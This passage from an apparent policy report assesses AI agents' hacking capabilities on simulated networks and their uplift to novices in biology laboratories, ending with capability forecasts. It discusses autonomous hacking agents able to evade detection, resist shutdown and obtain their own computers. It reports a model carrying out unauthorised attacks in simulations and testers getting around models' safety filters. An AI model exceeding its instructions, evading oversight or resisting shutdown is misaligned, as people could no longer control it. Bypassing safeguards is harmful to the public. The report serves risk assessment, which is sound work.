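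An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, for many of the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better approach. An agent can therefore recover well from failed commands but still struggle to replace a failed idea. Calculations that treat steps as independent don't account for this second kind of failure, because an agent can carry out every step of a bad plan correctly.

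Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The researchers included Kapoor and Narayanan, whose sceptical view of AI's impact appeared earlier, but also staff from the UK's AI Security Institute. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced similar failures. Stronger models than these two are now available, so the result applies to the summer of 2026.

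Most of the break-ins by agents in 2026 probably resemble the engineering more than the research, because the agents targeted known kinds of weakness and a successful login or a stolen file is clear evidence of progress. An attack on an unfamiliar industrial system or a laboratory project that keeps failing for no obvious reason could involve more of the judgement that these agents lacked.

OpenAI's figures also show that agents still need help with ordinary long tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, though researchers may have preferred to do that work themselves.

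These figures come from OpenAI's own classification of its staff's work, which nobody outside the company has checked, but OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate how much help its products need. It doesn't report how many of the interventions were essential, and some may have happened because researchers changed their minds.

On the four-level scale, an agent that needs an occasional correction is an operator. How much protection the need for correction gives depends on the user's skill. An experienced hacker can check on the agent every few hours, notice that it has gone off course and redirect it. A novice may not recognise the mistake, especially if the agent has just reported success, and would have to let it continue.

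## Whether success in cyber tests carries over to defended targets

The agents that raided websites in 2026 mostly attacked weakly defended sites, so their success is poor evidence of how they would fare against an organisation with a competent security team. Simulated networks could provide better evidence, but the best-known ones have no defenders.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested models on capture-the-flag challenges adapted from public ones, then began building its own cyber ranges. Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) explains that such challenges are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems, and that they represent defensive monitoring poorly.

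AISI still uses puzzles to measure individual skills. The puzzles have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for specialists with at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

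Solving a puzzle depends largely on knowledge, because someone who recognises the type of flaw may need only a few actions. On a range, the agent also has to decide which machine to try next, keep track of what it has found and notice when an approach is not working. A password found on the third machine may be useless until the agent reaches the ninth, many hours later. An agent could know every technique the range requires and still fail because it forgot the password or never looked for it.

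Comparisons between models support the idea that ranges test agency more than puzzles do. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice-level puzzles, and UC Today notes that several rivals, including Claude Opus 4.6, did about as well. But Mythos got much further than any of them on AISI's main range. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on puzzles but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range.

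Neither comparison is conclusive. Puzzles that most strong models solve show little about differences in their knowledge. AISI points out that a model that stalls on a cyber range may lack either the skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long operation.

### Results on AISI's ranges

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network. It can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

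The table combines AISI's April results with results from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Reported | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 steps on average, no complete attack |
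| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 steps on average, complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Complete in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 steps on average, complete in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 steps on average, complete in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

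Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished only twice in an earlier set of results. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, and the best average rose from 22 to 28.5 in about three months.

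More than one company has made this progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished The Last Ones.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got about as far on average as Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, whereas UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the safeguards on the US models to measure what they could do.

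Kimi did much worse on a separate test with 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The leading models turned an average of 20 of them into exploits of the most serious kind, which let an attacker hijack the target, but Kimi managed none. Kimi still finished the range once, so an agent apparently doesn't have to be outstanding at writing exploits to take over a weakly defended network.

Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker from making repeated attempts. AISI put the price of a full 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker willing to spend more could probably get further.

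AISI also has an industrial range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on a network that controls machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. One model's results on one simulated site are weak evidence, but the earlier failure is no longer a good reason to think these agents can't attack industrial networks.

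### AgentCyberRange

Outside researchers can't run The Last Ones, so *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open alternative in two parts. The first contains 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Of these, 56 were publicly known, 18 were not, and the researchers planted the other 36.

The second part contains eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, but only 43 are on an intended route through a network. The rest are decoys or supporting services. At the hardest setting, the agent gets only the addresses it can reach from outside. It earns credit for controlling a machine by leaving a marker there that a separate program can find. The agent's own claims of success don't count, although they do in some tallies of real break-ins.

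Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold. The table shows the share of tasks each solved without hints. The first two columns of figures are averages over three attempts. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Web applications | Networks | Networks, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
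| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of its attempts on the networks, and the researchers left those out of its score.

GPT-5.5 took over AISI's whole network in some attempts but solved less than a third of the network tasks here, under different conditions. Agents had at most 500 steps and two hours for each network, and most of the machines they found were dead ends. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that higher limits might raise the scores.

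When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which web addresses contained flaws, its score on the web applications doubled from 16.1% to 32.1%. Also telling it the type of each flaw added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.5 could often exploit a flaw once told where to look, so its main difficulty was exploring the application thoroughly enough to find it. Its detection rate fell from 35% for flaws two interactions away from the starting page to 11% for those six away.

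On the networks, a map of the connections hardly helped GPT-5.5. When it also received details of the weaknesses, its score rose to 46.3%, but it still failed more than half of the tasks. In one network, agents took control of a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the login details they needed to enter the next system. An experienced intruder would probably have done so. None of the six agents completed that route, and neither did an agent designed for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses.

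Some of the networks had defences, including anti-virus software and decoy services that record anyone who accesses them. In a few, an AI system acted as a defender, responding to suspicious activity. When anti-virus software removed an agent's malicious file, the agent could change the file and regain access. In one defended network, GPT-5.5 reached the third of three separate sections but never took over the whole network.

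But the agents repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs, which could have exposed them in a real attack. Liu and colleagues don't compare the same network with its defences on and off, so the results show that agents can get past some defences, but not how much those defences lower their success rate.

### What the ranges leave out

The most important omissions from The Last Ones are active defenders and any penalty for being noticed. Suppose an agent would succeed with probability *s* if nobody were watching, and each of its actions has an independent chance *d* of getting it expelled. Its chance of completing an attack of *n* actions is then

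*s*(1 − *d*)^*n*

On a monitored network, each action an agent takes, including each retry of a failed step, is another chance to get caught. In a hypothetical example, an agent that needs 500 actions and succeeds 60% of the time without defenders would succeed 36% of the time if each action carried a 0.1% risk of expulsion, and about 0.4% of the time if the risk were 1%. If the same agent needed only 100 actions, it would still succeed 22% of the time at the higher risk. Tests on a range without defenders can therefore badly overestimate an agent's chances against a defended target.

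The value of *d* depends at least as much on the defenders as on the agent. At a small company where nobody reads the alerts, *d* may be close to zero no matter how noisy the agent is, and the undefended range is then a fairly realistic test.

The Last Ones also guarantees that a route exists, because its designers built one in. On a real network, an attacker can't tell whether hours of failure mean that the route is hard to find or that there isn't one. Giving the agent initial access is another simplification, since gaining that access may be the hardest part of an attack on a careful organisation. AgentCyberRange partly avoids this simplification, because its agents must first break into an outward-facing machine.

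Unfamiliar systems are harder to simulate. Language models have learned about common software from a great deal of public text, but a company's custom-built system may have no public documentation. AgentCyberRange comes close to testing an agent on unfamiliar systems by including 18 previously undisclosed flaws. GPT-5.5 also found a serious flaw that the researchers hadn't known about, but it was in a widely used open-source program, so finding it is only weak evidence that the agent could handle a system unlike anything in its training.

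Cooling Tower also leaves out physical consequences. An agent that completes it has shown that it can carry out the digital part of an industrial attack in a simulation. Real machinery may have safety devices that work without a computer, and Cooling Tower doesn't test whether an attack would get past them.

### Tests with defences

AISI said in April 2026 that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The July assessment of Kimi K3 still used a range without them. A few other tests have added some form of defence.

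The most relevant study is *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular. Irregular found that Astra could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and reported a sharp increase in overall cyber capability. But Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This suggests that better attack skills don't automatically bring better stealth. The comparison covers only two models, though, and a 52% score doesn't mean that Astra would escape detection in half of real attacks.

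AISI tested several models on a staging copy of its own systems, which had the same defences as the originals. All of the models found weaknesses worth fixing, and a basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of their activity as a security event. Even a noisy agent may go unnoticed if the monitoring is poor. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so the basic system's failure does not show how well AISI's defences work as a whole.

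Prinos and Brush (2026) evaluated AI agents as defenders. In a laboratory network, the agents configured Microsoft's commercial attack-detection software while an autonomous penetration-testing system tried to break in. Prinos and Brush both work at Horizon3.ai, which makes the attacking system. They also point out that leading attack-detection products now contain AI components that make their own decisions. If so, a model's success rate against a defended network could go out of date when the defence changes, even if the model stays the same.

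AISI concludes from its own ranges that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The break-ins of autumn 2026 are consistent with this. Success against well-defended networks remains unproven, and the evidence on stealth is a reason to doubt that the range results carry over to them. This limit may not last, though, because agents can already adapt to simple defences and developers have only just begun to measure how they handle other defences.

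### How present systems compare with a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent

Policy researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, for an AI system that could run an entire hacking operation without human supervision. At a minimum, it would have to match about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation, which is roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal group. On this report's scale, a HACCA would be an end-to-end agent that can also keep itself running.

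The definition requires an agent to have both offensive and operational abilities. It must be able to attack well-defended networks in many stages while avoiding detection and keeping access, and to sustain itself, for example by finding money and computers to run on. The table compares these requirements with the evidence so far.

| Requirement | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run an operation without human supervision | Partly met | Agents complete simulated attacks alone, but in real cases people chose the targets and usually handled what came after the break-in |
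| Carry out many-stage attacks on well-defended networks | Partly met | Complete attacks on undefended ranges and partial progress on defended ones, but no success on Irregular's fully hardened targets |
| Avoid detection and keep access | Partly met | Agents get past some anti-virus software but set off decoys and leave warnings |
| Sustain one operation for weeks or months at the level of a ten-person team | Untested | The Last Ones represents about 20 hours of one expert's work |
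| Set up and maintain its own infrastructure | Untested | The testers supply the machines and software |
| Coordinate many copies of itself | Partly met | Real attackers have run groups of agents, using coordination software that people provided |
| Obtain money and computing power | Untested | The testers pay for the model and the computers it uses |
| Resist being shut down | Untested | The range results don't cover attempts to shut down the agent itself |
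| Adapt and improve its own capabilities | Partly met | Agents change their approach during an attack, but the ranges don't test lasting improvements to their own software |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The campaign against online shops lasted about three weeks, which might seem to meet the duration requirement, but it consisted of many separate break-ins of about a day each. An agent could forget one shop before starting on the next, whereas a long operation inside a single network requires it to remember what it has done and stay hidden throughout. Agents have also done part of the work of maintaining infrastructure by repairing rented computers during research projects, but someone else had rented the computers for them.

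Agents might still succeed at some of the steps that haven't been tested. Renting a server, for example, is probably easier than several of the steps on AISI's range. Staying hidden for months while defenders search for the intruder seems much harder, and an agent may get only one chance at some steps. A model that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts when failure has no consequences could still be too unreliable for that kind of operation.

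A HACCA could also be dangerous if its operators lost control of it, because it could keep running without them. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks show that an agent may exceed its instructions, but some requirements for a HACCA remain untested, including whether it could pay for its own computers and survive a determined effort to stop it.

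An agent that had to do everything itself would be limited by its weakest ability, so current systems are probably some way from meeting the full definition. An attacker who supervises an agent needs much less from it, because the attacker can rent the servers, pay for the model and buy stolen login details to get the agent started. The agent is then left with the part of the work that the ranges already test. Supplying these things gives investigators more ways to trace the attacker, but many criminals already accept that risk when they do all the hacking themselves.

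## Whether biological knowledge becomes laboratory success

A criminal who supervises a hacking agent can supply the servers and money it lacks, but in biology the person usually has to do the physical work as well. Models have outscored most virologists on written questions since early 2025, so much of the dispute about biological risk is over whether expert-level advice lets an unskilled person succeed in the laboratory. Even if it doesn't, a more agentic model might make success possible by coaching the person better or running the equipment itself.

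### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

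For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks that resembled parts of producing a virus. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory skills. They also had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

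The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models look more useful in the rest of the data. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

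After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could moderately reduce the chance of success, leave it unchanged or more than double it.

### What nine completions can show

Four people finished in the group with models and five in the group without, so two more completions would have put the group with models ahead. The result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be or multiplying it by 2.6, so it is very weak evidence about whether they helped.

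Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, much higher than the rates they actually saw. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial is much more informative about large effects. If 4 of 77 people finish, the true completion rate is probably between about 1% and 13%. That rules out the 40% the researchers had planned for, at least with those models and in those conditions, as well as what most specialists expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) collected predictions of the result from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast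 for the group with models was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%.

The surprise did not change their view of the danger much. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or deliberately, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A completion rate of about 5% is hard to translate into risk. Someone who had to do everything alone would presumably succeed less often, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the tasks separately. But a determined person might succeed more often, since they could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The five people who finished with only the internet show that a few novices can do this much without AI.

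### Why the age of the models matters

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that it took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that companies launched four leading models while it was under way. Righetti would like to see such a trial every six months.

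Newer models would make little difference if novices failed mainly because they were clumsy. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and the think tank RAND, suggests that clumsiness was only part of the problem. The paper analyzes the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It closely examines one core task, in which participants had to choose materials before doing any work by hand. This choice required only a computer, so the models should have been good at it.

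The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having chosen correctly, but this included anyone who had requested the right materials, even if they had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

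If all 60 people who ordered any materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. More than half of the people who chose correctly still failed. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, though it's hard to say how much.

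Forecasters expected only a small change if someone repeated the trial. They predicted a median completion rate of 7% for people with access to models in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. When they made these predictions, they had seen the trial's results but not the new analysis of why people failed.

Nobody appears to have published a bench trial with 2026 models yet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, mentions bench trials at an early stage and describes a planning trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either Beam or Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial only weakly supports this because it had very few participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and it compared the two models with each other instead of with the internet.

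UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, is more positive about what novices can do. It reports that in internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship when they checked the cell-growing task. AISI doesn't give success rates or describe a comparison group, so these studies can't settle whether models help novices succeed.

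### Why written tests show larger gains

Models help novices much more when all the work is on paper or on a computer.

| Study | What participants did | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 pilot | Basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift among eight people |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed all three, against 6.6% without |
| UK AISI | Wrote a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
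| Zhang and colleagues | Eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic's 2025 trials | Wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Much higher scores and fewer critical failures |

The comparison group in each study had only the internet. The AISI figure is an odds ratio, which sounds larger than the change in probability. If 20% of the internet group could write a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% of the group with models could.

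A novice can submit a model's answer to a written test without understanding it, but still has to carry out a laboratory procedure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. On VCT, for example, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That is above the virologists' average, but models alone scored about twice as high.

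The results of written studies and bench trials also differ partly because they define success differently. Suppose a plan is graded on ten elements, and the internet group gets five right on average while the group with a model gets eight. The second group's score is 60% higher, but if all ten elements are essential, the average plan from either group would still fail. Hong and colleagues saw something similar at the bench, where the group with models was ahead on nearly every small step but not on completing the core tasks.

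AISI tested some model-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. This shows that the instructions can work, but a novice may still be unable to follow them.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics think the bench results reflect a lasting barrier. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than having the right genetic material.

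Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that every step of building a bioweapon has to succeed, so help with a few steps leaves the overall odds very low. This is right for one unskilled person. But in her example of seven steps with a 50% chance each, a model that raised two of them to 90% would roughly triple the chance of completing all seven, from 0.8% to 2.5%. That chance is still low, but the increase matters more if many people try.

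Others think that the barrier is getting lower, or was never as high as the sceptics believe. In a January 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, said that VCT had disproved the claim that AI could never overcome tacit knowledge. He conceded that a written test can't measure skills such as pipetting.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, claiming that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They argue from examples of what models can explain, whereas the trial measured what people managed to do. The trial's result makes their claim hard to accept for the average novice using a mid-2025 model, but it is weaker evidence about an unusually motivated or talented person.

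In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic also doubts the barrier between biological knowledge and laboratory success, partly because of a pilot study it ran in 2024. All eight participants did surprisingly well in the laboratory, including those without Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that the study was very small and the work fairly basic, so the result is only weak evidence.

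In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but think some dangerous outcomes may not require it.

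The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, many people failed before manual skill could have mattered. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Olvera's view that people learn laboratory work by watching. But anyone can watch YouTube for free, so needing to watch someone is a much lower barrier than needing a mentor.

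If Jia and colleagues are right, the combination to worry about is a person who has learned the basic skills and a model that supplies the judgement. This could fail if the person can't describe a problem well enough to get useful advice, or can't tell, as an experienced biologist might, when the advice is wrong. Joe Torres, another senior author on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

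### People who already have some skill

This is why Moulange thinks research has concentrated too much on novices. A person may be too unskilled for any advice to help, or skilled enough to need none. He expects AI to be most helpful to people between these extremes, who have real skill but important gaps. The more difficult the project, the more skill a person needs before AI makes a difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

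Moulange's evidence is a series of Anthropic studies of biologists with doctorates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, and Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount. With Claude Opus 4.5, they came close to a level that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. The studies appear to have used written tasks, so they have the same limits as the other planning studies.

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested how much models help experienced biologists, who may benefit most. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped participants grow cells, but all the participants were novices. Righetti considers expert trials essential but much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

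Developers have had to make their own judgements. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

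The June finding is compatible with the disappointing result for novices. Well-resourced actors can pay for a laboratory, materials and trained staff, so advice may be what they lack. The finding also concerns a model about a year newer than most of those in the trial. But "significantly uplift" doesn't mean these actors would succeed. Anthropic also has to be cautious, because it would be responsible for releasing a dangerous model.

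Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision notes that the decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations are slow to repeat, the same problem Righetti describes for bench trials.

The June finding also applies to a model without safeguards, but AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. This is getting harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from one model, and over seven hours with a model released six months later. That might stop a novice, but a well-resourced group could probably afford an expert for a day. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anyone can also cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model, although the best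 open models are less capable than the leading closed ones.

### An agent that coaches a person

Participants in the trial had to know when to ask the models for help and what to ask. Many did not use the models fully, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. A more agentic coach could, unprompted, ask for a photograph at each stage, compare the materials on the bench with the plan, keep a record of what had happened and interrupt when something looked wrong. This would address at least some of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues found, because people could get good advice without knowing what to ask.

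Other results suggest that active coaching might have limited benefits. People who used the models more in the trial were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although more use of a passive chatbot may be weak evidence about the effect of an active coach. A coach is also limited by what it can see, and a photograph doesn't show how firmly someone is holding a tube. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, could make demonstrations easier.

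A coach also needs the judgement to choose the next experiment, and current agents are still weak at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked what the laboratory should do next. It graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

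Given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. They seem to have lacked the judgement to use it unprompted, much like the agents that wrote unsuccessful AI research papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But the test was small, with 20 tasks and one attempt at each, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's isn't always a bad one. The tasks also required research decisions. A novice repeating an established procedure has an easier problem, which is mainly to work out why it failed.

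Even that requires the coach to read messy results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. OpenAI made it because older tests use images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday lab work. A coach would see many of both, especially when helping a beginner.

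### An agent that runs a laboratory

An agent that directs machines doesn't need a person with good manual skills, but it does need software skills, many of which agents already have. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, wrote instructions that a robot followed to complete a routine procedure. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can also begin to use specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise that people need.

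Two larger projects show the progress made by late 2026. In one, OpenAI worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic laboratory in Boston that takes remote orders. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments over six months to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record.

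GPT-5's share of that achievement is uncertain. The largest improvement came when the team gave the model internet access and data analysis tools, but they improved two of the ingredients at the same time. The internet access also let the model read a paper by the laboratory whose record it was trying to beat.

The other project is AutoDNA, built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes how AutoDNA's agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the equipment that carries it out. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

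| | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Designed the experiments in detail | Planned the work and coordinated the equipment |
| **Machines** | Carried out the experiments | Carried out the experiments |
| **People** | Chose the problem, set the limits and improved some ingredients | Built the laboratory, prepared and restocked supplies, fixed some faults and interpreted some results |

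On the four-level scale, the agents in both projects are operators. Neither project shows that agents could do the same with dangerous biology. Ginkgo made its protein without living cells, and AutoDNA worked only with DNA and similar molecules. Agents are weakest when feedback is slow and unclear, and cells and viruses would probably give slower and less clear feedback. The AutoDNA paper doesn't test whether a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

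Such laboratories still need expertise from the people who build and maintain them, but Turner points out that the person requesting an experiment no longer needs it. Since March 2026, Ginkgo's Cloud Lab has offered an agent that takes a protocol in plain language and gives a price for running it, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

Ordinary laboratories are changing more slowly. In a spring 2026 survey reported by R&D World, 54% of 300 industry leaders saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 13% in automating scientific workflows and experiments, and 1% in laboratory work itself. A malicious person would therefore have few automated laboratories to choose from. Building one takes money and technical skill, so this option suits the same well-resourced groups that Anthropic is worried about.

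Anyone else would have to order the work from a company, whose staff might notice something suspicious. That protection depends on the staff or their software checking what customers want to make, as Hendrycks and Hiscott proposed in 2025. Turner warns that a laboratory can be safe to operate without good biosecurity. For example, a system might stop an experiment that would damage the equipment but accept one that could harm the public. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

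## What capability forecasts say about timing

By late 2026, agents could take over undefended networks, but nobody had shown that they could take over a well-defended one or guide a novice through a difficult laboratory project. To estimate when agents will be able to do these things, forecasters usually extend a measured trend. They most often use METR's time horizon because it has grown fairly steadily and is measured in hours of skilled human work, which is easy to understand.

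### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from its present length *H*₀ to a target length *H*₁ is

months needed = *d* × log₂(*H*₁ ÷ *H*₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two lengths. Going from two hours to 16 hours takes three doublings, or one year if each doubling takes four months.

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, and at 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. If the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the time needed to reach it depends on how quickly the horizon doubles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. More recent estimates are close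 to four months.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
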